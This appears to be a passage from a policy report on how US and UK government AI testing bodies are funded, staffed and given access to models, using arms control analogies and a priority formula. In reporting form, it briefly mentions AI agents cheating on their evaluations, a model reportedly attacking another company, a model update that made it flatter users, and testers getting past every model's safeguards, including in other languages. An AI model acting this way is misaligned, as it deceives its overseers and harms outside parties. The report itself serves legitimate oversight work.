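A president could, within days, restore the under secretary's invitation, vote and right to send memoranda. Congress would need longer, though Wulf recalled that the law creating ACDA took only a little over three months in 1961. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation has recommended restoring the under secretary's separate seat at the NSC.

A seat created by statute would be harder to remove than one created by directive, but a statute still leaves the president a good deal of control. The U.S. Code's *Assistant Secretary of State for Verification and Compliance* gives that official a seat in interagency groups, but the president can waive the requirement on national security grounds. The requirement also doesn't apply to groups where the Secretary or the under secretary already sits, unless one of them sends the assistant secretary instead.

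The practice of using the right is harder to restore than the right itself. Graham thought the 1997 compromise could have worked only if the under secretary had dissented often enough for colleagues to accept it as normal. Holum thought the structure might have taken hold with more time. Twenty months under one president, with ACDA's own former director in the post, was too short to test it. A fair test would have to include at least one change of president, so rebuilding the practice probably takes more than four years, even if the rule can be restored in a day.

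The Senate can improve the odds a little by asking nominees whether they support arms control before confirming them, as Graham urged. But it cannot control how a secretary of state reacts to an under secretary's first dissenting memorandum, and an under secretary whose career is ruined by sending one is unlikely to send another.

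## Government AI safety bodies in late 2026

An AI safety body is a government institute that tests advanced AI models and advises on their risks. Britain and the United States each announced one in November 2023, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park in England, so both are about three years old. ACDA, by contrast, had almost 38 years to build up its specialists and files before its merger. Both AI institutes are still open, but the American one has had no permanent director since July 2026 and has apparently published no model evaluations since then.

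### Names and remits

The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). President Trump later ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). By October 2026 CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

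The centre's work changed along with its name. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a broader shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as giving models human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from cyberattacks. The centre's remit, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes testing whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. The centre also looks for hidden backdoors in foreign models, tracks competition with other countries, and opposes what it considers unnecessary foreign regulation of American technology.

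The remit lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of "demonstrable risks", but not people losing control of a model. In July, Representative Jay Obernolte cited that kind of incident as a reason to fund the centre, after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. The centre could probably study such incidents under its present remit, since the listed risks are only examples.

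The British government set up a taskforce in 2023 with £100 million. It became the AI Safety Institute that November and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers wanted it to focus on serious risks such as crime and threats to national security, and said it would not work on bias or free speech.

### Money and legal basis

Congress gave the American centre $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it had in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That is about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). The British institute therefore has about $80 million a year, which fits the roughly £66 million it had in 2025.

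Estimates of the centre's current funding differ slightly, perhaps because some include money from elsewhere in NIST. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, use a baseline of $11.0 million, while IFP, a think tank that wants the centre to grow, puts the centre's operating budget at $15 million. Estimates of how much funding the centre needs differ much more.

| Amount a year | What it refers to |
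|---|---|
| $10 million | Appropriation for each of fiscal 2024 to 2026 |
| $11.0 million | Current level in NIST's budget plan |
| $15 million | Operating budget, according to IFP |
| $20 million | House bill, fiscal 2027 to 2032 |
| $28.0 million | Trump administration's request for fiscal 2027 |
| $100 million | Amendment to the House bill, withdrawn |

The administration asked for more for the centre than the House bill would authorise, so it evidently wants much of the centre's work to continue. But the same request would cut funding for NIST's laboratories from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, about 14 percent. Because the centre would grow while the organisation around it shrank, other parts of NIST would have reason to want some of its money.

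The centre also lacks a law of its own. Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, would give it one and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved the bill 29–0 on 25 June. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called the bill's $20 million a year insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more than $20 million but didn't want the figure to endanger the bill. Even if the bill passes, Congress will have to appropriate the money separately each year.

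The committee reported the bill to the full House, the last step on record. The bill has the same January 2027 deadline as the latest OTA bill, though a new Congress could take it up again. Obernolte also put the same provisions into a broader draft with Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat. That draft would override many state AI laws, which is far more contentious than the testing centre, which the committee supported unanimously. If the centre and the override stay in the same bill, the centre's legal basis could depend on an unrelated dispute over state laws.

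A statute might protect the centre less than ACDA's statute protected that agency. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have reduced the independence of federal agencies and will significantly erode their role as neutral technical overseers. Congress could still require the centre to exist and publish its work, but the President would probably have considerable control over who runs it.

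The British institute has more money but no stronger legal basis. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and a minister could change its remit in 2025 without legislation. The Labour government said in 2024 that it wanted to make the institute more independent through legislation, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

### Directors and technical staff

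In April 2026 the American centre got a new director, who lost the job within days. Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, took over that month and resigned in July. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a department official described Fall's appointment as interim from the start. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then also became acting head of the centre. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but had not done so by 8 November.

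The centre had three heads in about four months. The engineers who run the tests can presumably work for a while without a permanent director, but a company deciding whether to share an unreleased model may want to know who will be responsible for its secrets next year. Andrew Semmel found that similar turnover among senior officials was a handicap in arms control talks.

Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told Obernolte at a hearing in July that the centre needed more resources. He said people with the necessary skills are hard to recruit because they can easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted to bring them in for "tours of duty", working for the government temporarily. This could bring in current expertise quickly, as UNSCOM did by borrowing inspectors, but the centre would lose what they had learned unless they overlapped with their successors. Obernolte proposed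 an amendment to remove the bill's cap on the number of critical technical experts the centre could hire, but withdrew it because the right number was unclear.

The centre seems particularly short of specialists with security clearances, since NIST describes the centre's own national security evaluations as unclassified. The centre works with the Defense and Energy departments and the intelligence agencies, which employ many people with clearances. It may have some cleared staff of its own, but the government has given others the leading role in classified testing.

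Britain's institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025, many of them from AI companies or universities, and could pay them well above normal civil service rates. Its size makes it much less dependent on a few individuals than a small centre is. But its staff are attractive to the companies whose models they test, so it has to keep competing for them.

### Access to unreleased models

The two institutes can test a model before its release only if the developer lets them. The American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. It added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The 2024 agreements promised access to major new models before and after release, but the Congressional Research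 Service points out that they did not require anyone to publish the results.

Executive Order 14409 set up another route in June 2026. The text in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out a process with three main steps:

1. Security agencies develop classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and set a threshold.
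2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, decides whether a model passes the threshold and so counts as a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

The order doesn't name CAISI. It requires the agencies in charge to consult the Secretary of Commerce, through NIST's director, when designing the process, but it doesn't list NIST among the bodies to consult on individual models. It rules out using the process to create a compulsory licence.

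The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and apply it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The government finished designing the voluntary framework by its August deadline, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished in September. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed test of hacking ability could help hackers, but outsiders can't tell how much of the framework needs to be secret.

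The government also has some power over companies that doesn't depend on their goodwill. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The centre has no such authority, but an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, gives it a more modest role in evaluating AI before the government buys it. A company that wants federal customers therefore has a commercial reason to cooperate.

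Voluntary access can start slowly, as it did in Britain. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading developers had not given the British institute their newest models before release, despite the promises made at Bletchley five months earlier. By the end of 2024, the British and American institutes had jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published the results. The British institute has since had regular access, but the developers still decide what to share and when.

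### Published evaluations

In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Trump administration had told the American centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Members of Congress began asking for an explanation in August.

The halt was not complete at first. NIST (2026) released an evaluation of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on 17 July, more than a month after the newspaper's report. The order may have exempted Chinese models, or officials may have let the centre finish work it had already started. The GLM-5.2 evaluation was still the newest model evaluation on the centre's website after the centre changed its name to CAISSI.

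If CAISI stopped publishing its evaluations, the public would lose findings like those in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) when it was released in June. The model's overall capabilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its cyber capabilities to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The centre also found it potentially harder to manipulate than other Chinese open-weight models, though users who run such a model themselves can remove its safeguards.

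The evaluation included a chart of the best American and Chinese models over time, which is the beginning of a data series. On its scale, a model with a 400-point lead has ten times the odds of solving a task. If the weaker model solves half of a set of tasks (odds of 1 to 1), the stronger one solves about 91 percent (odds of 10 to 1). The chart shows whether the gap between the two countries is growing, as long as the centre keeps the scale comparable when it replaces tasks that have become too easy.

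Halting publication does less damage than halting testing. If the centre still tests models and keeps the results, a later administration can publish them. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can run missed tests years later. Missed tests of models such as GPT-5.2 may be impossible to run later, because only the developer holds these models and it may retire or alter them. Nobody outside the government seems to know how much testing has continued, so the size of any gap in the results is uncertain.

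The British institute has the longer public series. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on tests of more than 30 models over two years. It found that models could complete about half of beginner-level cyber tasks, up from roughly a tenth. The institute's experts needed longer to break the safeguards of some newer models, but they eventually got past those of every system they tested.

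The institute's methods are also less likely to disappear than OTA's were. It released its testing software, Inspect, to the public in May 2024, and METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models, later adopted Inspect in place of its own software. The software can't replace the testers' judgement, for example about when to distrust a surprisingly good score. CAISI studied one cause of such scores, which is AI agents cheating on their evaluations.

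### The international network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. Britain and the United States had both removed "safety" from the names of their own institutes earlier that year.

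The network ran its joint tests mainly to improve its methods. In the first, in late 2024, institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in how they ran the same test could change the result. The second, in early 2025, covered two models in ten languages, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in another language. The third, in July 2025, tested AI agents, including whether they leaked sensitive information or helped with fraud or cyberattacks.

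These exercises gave the institutes working contacts and some shared procedures. They provide little evidence about whether governments would trust each other with dangerous findings, because anyone could download the models used in the first two. The network also has no treaty, unlike the chemical weapons inspectorate that went to Syria, and its members don't have to admit each other's testers.

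American participation is especially uncertain. The centre's remit still includes international work, but its stated aims are American dominance of technical standards and protection from foreign regulation. In a March presentation (NIST, 2026), the centre also lists shaping the international environment to support the adoption of American AI. These aims are compatible with joint research on testing, but partners who want to regulate American companies may be more careful about what they share.

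### Closer to the White House

In October the Trump administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. The officials would answer to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre. A White House official said that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions were made.

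On 8 November the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

Critics fear that political appointees could change or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others think the arrangement could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Their argument has some merit, because in June the centre had no assured role in deciding which models the NSA's process would cover, and Kratsios had already told Congress the centre needed more resources. An official who works with the President's advisers every week may also have more influence than one whose views first pass through NIST and the Commerce Department.

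But unlike ACDA's director, the centre's officials would have no legal right to this access. The move could also take three experienced people away from a small testing organisation. It probably didn't cause the halt to publication, which began about four months before the planned move. Kratsios and Cairncross may have influenced the centre's work by then, though.

### Evaluators inside the companies

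Some of the people best placed to examine the newest models now work for neither government. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff would get access similar to its employees'. Anthropic compared them to bank examiners who work inside the bank they supervise. Anthropic cannot veto the METR staff's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and narrower publishing rights.

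OpenAI followed with agreements for four assessors, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). The assessors are METR; Apollo Research, known for testing whether models deceive people; Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for understanding AI systems; and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask an assessor to delay publication.

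This access may be better than either government's. An evaluator inside a company can presumably see how a model developed and question the people who trained it, whereas an institute with 30 days and a finished model has to infer much of this. The evaluators are also gaining tacit knowledge that a government would find hard to rebuild, and a future institute might be able to hire some of them.

The comparison with bank examiners is limited because examiners can legally inspect a bank against its wishes, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and agreed the terms. The Federation of American Scientists wrote in September that AI safety claims still relied entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors they had picked. This leaves out the government institutes' tests but accurately describes the new arrangements.

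Both arrangements were also less than two months old at the start of December 2026. Neither has yet faced a report that could seriously delay a profitable model, so it is unclear how much the "narrow" redactions will remove, or what would happen if OpenAI asked for a long delay. METR works inside both companies, so scrutiny at both would suffer if it lost its funding or several experienced staff.

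## What an AI safety body should protect first

No AI safety body can afford to protect every capacity it might lose. A simple rule can help it choose:

priority = (chance of loss × yearly value × reconstruction time) / cost of protection

The chance of loss is the probability that the body loses the capacity within a planning period, such as five years, if it does nothing. The yearly value is what the capacity is worth for each year it works. The numerator is therefore the expected loss, and the score is the loss avoided per dollar spent. A score below 1 means protection would cost more than it saves.

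All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Capacity | Chance of loss | Value per year | Years to rebuild | Cost of protection | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive of test results | 0.5 | $2 million | 10 | $0.5 million | 20 |
| Senior evaluators | 0.6 | $5 million | 3 | $3 million | 3 |
| Office budget | 0.8 | $4 million | 1 | $5 million | 0.64 |

An AI safety body should protect its archive first, because copying it is cheap and replacing it would take ten years of testing. The office budget should come last, even though it is the most likely to be lost and is worth twice as much each year as the archive. Guaranteeing the budget is expensive, and a willing government can restore it within a year.

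This order depends on old results staying useful. If they lose 90 percent of their value, the archive is worth only $0.2 million a year, its score falls to 2, and the evaluators come first. The two scores are equal at a loss of 85 percent. A body can roughly estimate how much value its old results have kept by counting how often its staff go back to results more than a year old.

The rule leaves out the wait for political support, because most capacities are of little use while nobody in authority wants them. A public archive is an exception, since universities and companies can use it during the wait. Counting a four-year wait would raise the archive's score from 20 to 28.

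### Rankings from nuclear plants and conservation

Nuclear power plants already rank their staff in a similar way. In the IAEA's 2017 guide *Knowledge Loss Risk Management in Nuclear Organizations*, managers rate each employee from 1 to 5 on how soon they will probably leave and how hard they would be to replace, then multiply the two ratings. Someone who will retire within a year, and whose job takes three to five years to learn, scores 25 and needs a replacement plan at once.

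The guide warns that managers tend to rate their best performers as irreplaceable. An excellent evaluator whose tests three colleagues could also run should score lower than an average one who is the only person who knows how a test works. The Tennessee Valley Authority, an American public utility, has used the method at its nuclear plants, but the IAEA concedes that implementation is "often a weak point". The ratings also leave out cost, so they identify the people whose loss poses the greatest risk but not where spending would help most.

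Conservation economists do include cost. Weitzman (1998), in *The Noah's Ark Problem*, worked out how to choose which species to save on a limited budget. Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman’s Noah’s Ark Problem* (2019) explains the terms of the resulting formula:

R = (D + U) × ΔP / C

R is a species' priority, D is how distinct it is from other species, and U is any other value it has. ΔP is how much protection raises its chance of survival, and C is what the protection costs.

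Weitzman's formula counts only how much protection reduces the chance of loss, whereas the simple rule assumes that protection always works. Suppose copying cuts the archive's chance of loss from 0.5 to 0.05, while better pay cuts the evaluators' chance of loss only from 0.6 to 0.4. The archive then scores 18 and the evaluators score 1. Even if old results have lost nine tenths of their value, the archive scores 1.8 and still comes first. So the evaluators overtake the archive in the earlier example only if $3 million is enough to keep them, which is doubtful when AI companies can outbid a government.

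The order can also change when the things worth saving depend on one another, as Courtois, Figuieres and Mulier (2014) showed for species in *Conservation Priorities when Species Interact*. If a predator is slightly more valuable than its prey, saving the prey may still be better because it helps both. Similarly, experienced evaluators make an archive more useful because they remember why a test gave odd results. If the archive were worth half as much without them, the evaluators' score would rise from 3 to 3.6. That wouldn't change the order here, but it could if the scores were closer.

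In these models, the best policy is to protect the highest-scoring item fully, then the next one, until the money runs out. With $2 million, the body in the example would copy its archive and spend the remaining $1.5 million on half of its plan to keep the evaluators. But funding half the plan may achieve little if the half of the team it keeps would have stayed anyway.

### Copies of records

Storing a second copy of an archive costs little, and most of the expense comes from deciding who may see which parts. UNMOVIC's spokesman told Arms Control Today in 2007 that most of the commission's documents were "sprinkled in some way" with information that could help someone build weapons, so the staff could not simply release the harmless files and lock up the rest.

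An AI safety body has the same problem. A report on whether a model can help someone make a pathogen may include the prompts that worked, along with the developer's secrets. The body can avoid most of the later sorting by writing up each test in two parts, with the scores and general method in one and the dangerous details in the other. A university library could hold copies of the first part, and an allied institute, or another department with secure storage, could hold the second.

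A successor also has to be able to find information in the files. In 2003 UNMOVIC was still scanning UNSCOM's documents, and it had built a database of Iraqi sites in which staff could trace every entry to a document in the archive (UNMOVIC, 2003).

The most easily lost detail of an AI test is probably the exact version of the model tested. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) gives an example from April 2025, when an unannounced update made OpenAI's GPT-4o more inclined to flatter its users. Earlier tests of its personality no longer described the model people were using. An archive that recorded only the name "GPT-4o" would mix results from different models. *Silent Updates* (2026) offers a checklist that a safety body could adapt for its own records. The checklist includes whether a developer names the exact version it evaluated and whether an outsider can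 match the model on sale to a published safety test.

Copies of files are little protection if nobody has permission to read them, as with UNMOVIC's sealed files. An AI safety body should settle who inherits access to its restricted files while it still has staff to argue for a sensible arrangement.

### Retained models

Good records let a successor repeat an old test only if the old model still runs, and models can disappear within weeks. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) ranked eight models accessed through an online provider, which withdrew four of them a month after the measurements. By then, ten of the fifteen models named in the study were gone. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) includes a column for papers published after the model they used was retired.

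Some of the withdrawn models, such as Google's Gemma 3, are open-weight, so a researcher with enough hardware could still run them. The results may differ slightly, because hardware, software and the numerical precision of the stored model all affect its behaviour, according to *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026).

A safety body could keep a fixed set of perhaps ten open-weight models and, whenever it changes a test, run them all on both the old and new versions. If the models score five points higher on the new version, that version is easier, and the body can correct for the difference. This is like running an old and a new instrument side by side, and it needs only storage and some computing time. It works less well for the hardest tests, because if every open-weight model scores close to zero on both versions, the body can't tell whether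 the difficulty has changed.

The body depends on developers for access to closed models. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it releases for at least as long as the company exists. Storing weights is much cheaper than keeping a model available. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* cites cost and complexity as the reasons for retiring old models. The Decoder reported that the company made an exception for Opus 3 after retiring it in January 2026 but has made no similar commitment for later models, and that its costs rise roughly in line with the number of models it offers.

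A safety body needs a contract that lets it ask the developer to run a stored model for a week or so when there is a new test. The model doesn't have to be available to the public all year. But the contract fails if the developer goes bankrupt. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) cites a proposal for "evidentiary model escrow", in which a third party would presumably hold retired models as evidence. Whoever held several companies' models would be an obvious target for thieves, so security would probably cost far more than storage. If an AI model graded the original answers, someone has to keep that model too.

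### Staff who can come back

The easiest way to protect expertise is to record some of it before people leave. The IAEA suggests exit interviews, videos of people doing rare tasks, and having a successor shadow the expert. UNMOVIC had its inspectors write a chapter of lessons in their own words, including their mistakes. An AI safety body could do the same after each major evaluation. This would take a few days' work. The method fails when experts hold back because they think sharing what they know will make them dispensable, and this fear is strongest just before a closure.

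A right of return would let staff who move to another department or a nonprofit reclaim their old grade if the body reopens. It costs almost nothing until someone uses it. Wulf and colleagues proposed something close to this for ACDA's former experts, but only nine years after the merger. It would have been more useful as a term of the merger. Even with this right, few evaluators would probably give up a much higher salary at an AI company to return, and those who did might own shares in a company they had to test.

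A reserve list can include people who never worked for the body full-time. Findlay (2004), in *Preserving UNMOVIC*, noted that the commission's permanent staff had shrunk by about 10 percent since inspections stopped, while its list of outside inspectors had not shrunk. Findlay took this as a sign that governments were still willing to lend people. That is reasonable, but people can stay on a list long after they have forgotten their training. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, published a warning in 2004 that without a permanent body the UN would have to improvise teams of inspectors who had uneven training and had never worked together.

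The CTBTO, the organisation preparing to enforce the nuclear test ban, shows what it takes to keep such a list ready for use. It began developing its training programme in 1997 and has about 170 trained inspectors on its list after three rounds of courses. It has no standing inspectorate, and its inspectors cannot carry out a real inspection until the treaty enters into force, according to CTBTO's *Training the third generation of on-site inspectors*. Until then, they practise in exercises. The one planned for Namibia in 2026 was to involve around 250 people and 150 tonnes of equipment, according to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO’s Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*.

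AI evaluators need far less equipment, so their exercises should cost much less. Finding suitable people is harder, because many of the best-qualified candidates work for the companies they would have to examine.

### The price of staying ready

The United States has estimated the cost of restoring one capacity faster: the ability to test nuclear weapons, which it last did in 1992. Kucia's *Energy Department Endorses Shorter Preparation for Nuclear Test* reports that in 2003 the country needed 24 to 36 months to resume testing, and that the department proposed to cut this to 18 months for $83 million, plus $25 million to $30 million a year. Over ten years, this would cost between $330 million and $390 million and shorten the preparation time by 6 to 18 months.

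The shorter target didn't last. Test readiness has had no separate funding since fiscal 2010, and the goal is still 24 to 36 months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). Readiness funding is easy to cut because cutting it has no visible effect.

Steeves (2020), in *Ready, Set, Getting to Go*, reported that the special cables that stop radioactive gas from escaping during a nuclear test had lain in the Nevada desert for almost 30 years, and that nobody made them any more. Retired scientists often guided the practice exercises because they were among the last people with first-hand experience of a test. Steeves also counted at least 15 specialties that have to work together, and argued that practising them separately is not enough. An AI safety body could apply this by carrying out one complete evaluation every year, from negotiating access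 to reporting the result, even if it has money for little else.

Spending on readiness can also go to the wrong step. According to the Congressional Research Service, a 2012 National Academies study found that environmental and safety rules would delay a nuclear test more than the technical work would. For an AI safety body, the slow steps may be access contracts and security clearances. If so, a signed contract that a successor can use immediately would save more time than computing equipment would.

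### Agreements, legal duties and outside partners

An access agreement between one institute and one company ends when the institute does. If several institutes sign it together, the others can carry on. The inspections in Iraq had some of this protection because the nuclear inspectors worked for the IAEA. A joint agreement takes longer to negotiate, and a company may share less if several governments will see the information. It also fails if the remaining institutes can't do the missing one's work, for example because they lack its classified information about how terrorists might use a model.

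A legal duty to publish is easy to create, but officials can neglect it, as the State Department did with its reports on military spending. A better law would list a few things that the body must publish by a fixed date, such as which models it tested, when it tested them, and their main scores. Officials could still miss the deadline, but outsiders would notice, and officials could not quietly shrink the report to a pamphlet. The law would also need an exception for dangerous results, and a government could abuse that exception.

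The law can also protect a safety body's funding. Holum thought a revived ACDA could rely on another department for administrative support, provided the department couldn't "starve it into submission" by controlling its funds. Findlay suggested an endowment for a permanent UNMOVIC, funded by rich governments and foundations. An endowment would protect a body from yearly budget fights, but it is expensive to set up and may give donors too much influence.

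Universities and nonprofits can keep a capacity in use after a government gives it up, as Climate Central did with the disaster database. A safety body can prepare for this by running some tests with such partners from the start. It would have to fund them through grants and give up some control over quality. The arrangement fails if the partner depends on the same budget, because a government that closes the body will probably cancel its grants too.

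### Knowledge that ages within months

A sceptic could object that this effort would preserve things that soon won't matter. Models saturate benchmarks, tricks for breaking one model's safeguards stop working on the next, and an evaluator who leaves for two years comes back to unfamiliar systems.

This objection is strong against much of the archive, which is why old results lose nine tenths of their value in the invented example. But it also applies to people, because a newcomer to a field that changes this fast has less old experience to catch up on. If a good recruit could replace a senior evaluator after one year instead of three, the evaluators' score would fall from 3 to 1, and the archive would rank first again with 2.

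Some knowledge also stays useful for a long time. A successor would still want to know how earlier models cheated on tests, which companies delayed access, and how quickly a dangerous ability grew. A safety body should therefore put less effort into preserving particular prompts than into preserving the reasons for its judgements and a few results that it can compare over many years.

### Help from AI tools

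AI systems can already search millions of pages, write test software and answer a recruit's questions at any hour, so they could plausibly shorten the training of new evaluators a good deal. They also make it worth keeping untidy material, such as failed tests and internal arguments, that no human successor would have time to read. The Los Alamos nuclear laboratory has been digitising an archive of more than 10 million documents, according to Steeves. A new employee with an AI tool could use such a collection far more fully than one with a paper index.

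This makes records more valuable relative to staff, but the body still needs staff. An AI tool can't retrieve a conversation that nobody wrote down or give a recruit a security clearance, and having one won't necessarily make companies trust a new team. Using a tool from a company whose models the body tests would also create a conflict of interest. An open-weight model running on the body's own computers would avoid this, though it would probably be less capable.

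### Whether outside evaluators are enough

METR and other outside groups already work inside two of the leading companies. If they continue, a government may not need to spend as much to preserve its own testers. In Weitzman's terms, these groups make the government's testers less distinct. If outsiders could do 60 percent of the senior evaluators' work, the evaluators' yearly value would fall from $5 million to $2 million and their score from 3 to 1.2.

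The remaining 40 percent includes the work that is hardest to hand over. Outside groups generally lack classified intelligence, and they depend on agreements that companies can decline to renew. To get around the second problem, the Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors and assign them to companies. Fees from companies that opted in would fund it. Testing skill would then survive outside government even if an institute closed.

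The clearinghouse would be a good way to spread expertise, but it would be a government body that a later government could close. Companies could also leave after a few unwelcome audits, since it would be voluntary. Outside evaluators seem able to replace much of the routine testing, but a government that relied on them would still need a few people who can read secret material and tell when an audit is poor.

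### Protecting a body that should close

Protection can keep open a body that should close. UNMOVIC stayed open for four years after its inspections ended because the Security Council could not agree on how to close it. If an AI safety body were captured by the industry or kept running tests that nobody uses, guaranteed funding would make it harder to replace with something better.

Retained models, reserve lists and copies of records make a body easier to rebuild without making it harder to close. A statute or an endowment does make it harder to close, so either one should expire after a set period, such as the ten years proposed for GAO's technology unit.

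But making a body easy to rebuild can also make it easier to close. Steeves recounts that after the Soviet Union suddenly resumed nuclear testing in 1961, the American military chiefs would support future test limits only if the United States kept the ability to resume testing. Readiness made it easier for them to accept a halt. A minister who wants to close an AI institute could point to its archive and reserve list as proof that nothing would be permanently lost. One answer is that readiness can decay, as it has in the test programme during a halt of more than 30 years.

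### If transformative AI is near, or decades away

Transformative AI means AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. People disagree widely about when it will arrive, and the date affects which of a safety body's capabilities are worth protecting.

If it is three years away and a government that closed its AI safety body would take two years to change its mind, any capacity that takes more than a year to rebuild would come back too late. The loss of any such capacity would last the full three years, so rebuilding time would no longer distinguish between them. The table shows the invented example recalculated on this basis, with old results worth a tenth of their original value.

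| Capacity | Original score | Old results worth a tenth | Three years left, two-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive of test results | 20 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Senior evaluators | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Office budget | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.92 |

The evaluators now come first and the office budget moves up to second, because the best protection is to prevent the closure. A body in this position should spend its money on keeping its current evaluators and its access to unreleased models. It shouldn't wait for a new law if that would take two years, and it has little reason to start a training scheme that would take five years to produce experts. Copying the files still makes sense if it takes only a few days, since another institute, for example, may need them next month.

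If transformative AI is decades away, the body has to survive several changes of government. With a 20 percent chance of closure at each change, it would have only a 33 percent chance of surviving five, so it should expect to close at some point and prepare for that. This makes it more valuable to have a statute, support from more than one party, regular publication and an archive that others can use while the body is shut. Today's senior evaluators will have retired, so paying them to stay matters less than hiring and training a few people every year. Steady hiring avoids the shortage of mid-career experts that the State Department had in 2008.

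A body that doesn't know how long it has can start with measures that are cheap however long that turns out to be. Within a few months it could record exact model versions, place copies of its results with another institute and add a successor clause to its access agreements. Most of the remaining money should probably go to keeping the current evaluators. Losing them would do serious harm if AI advances quickly, and they would train their replacements if it doesn't.
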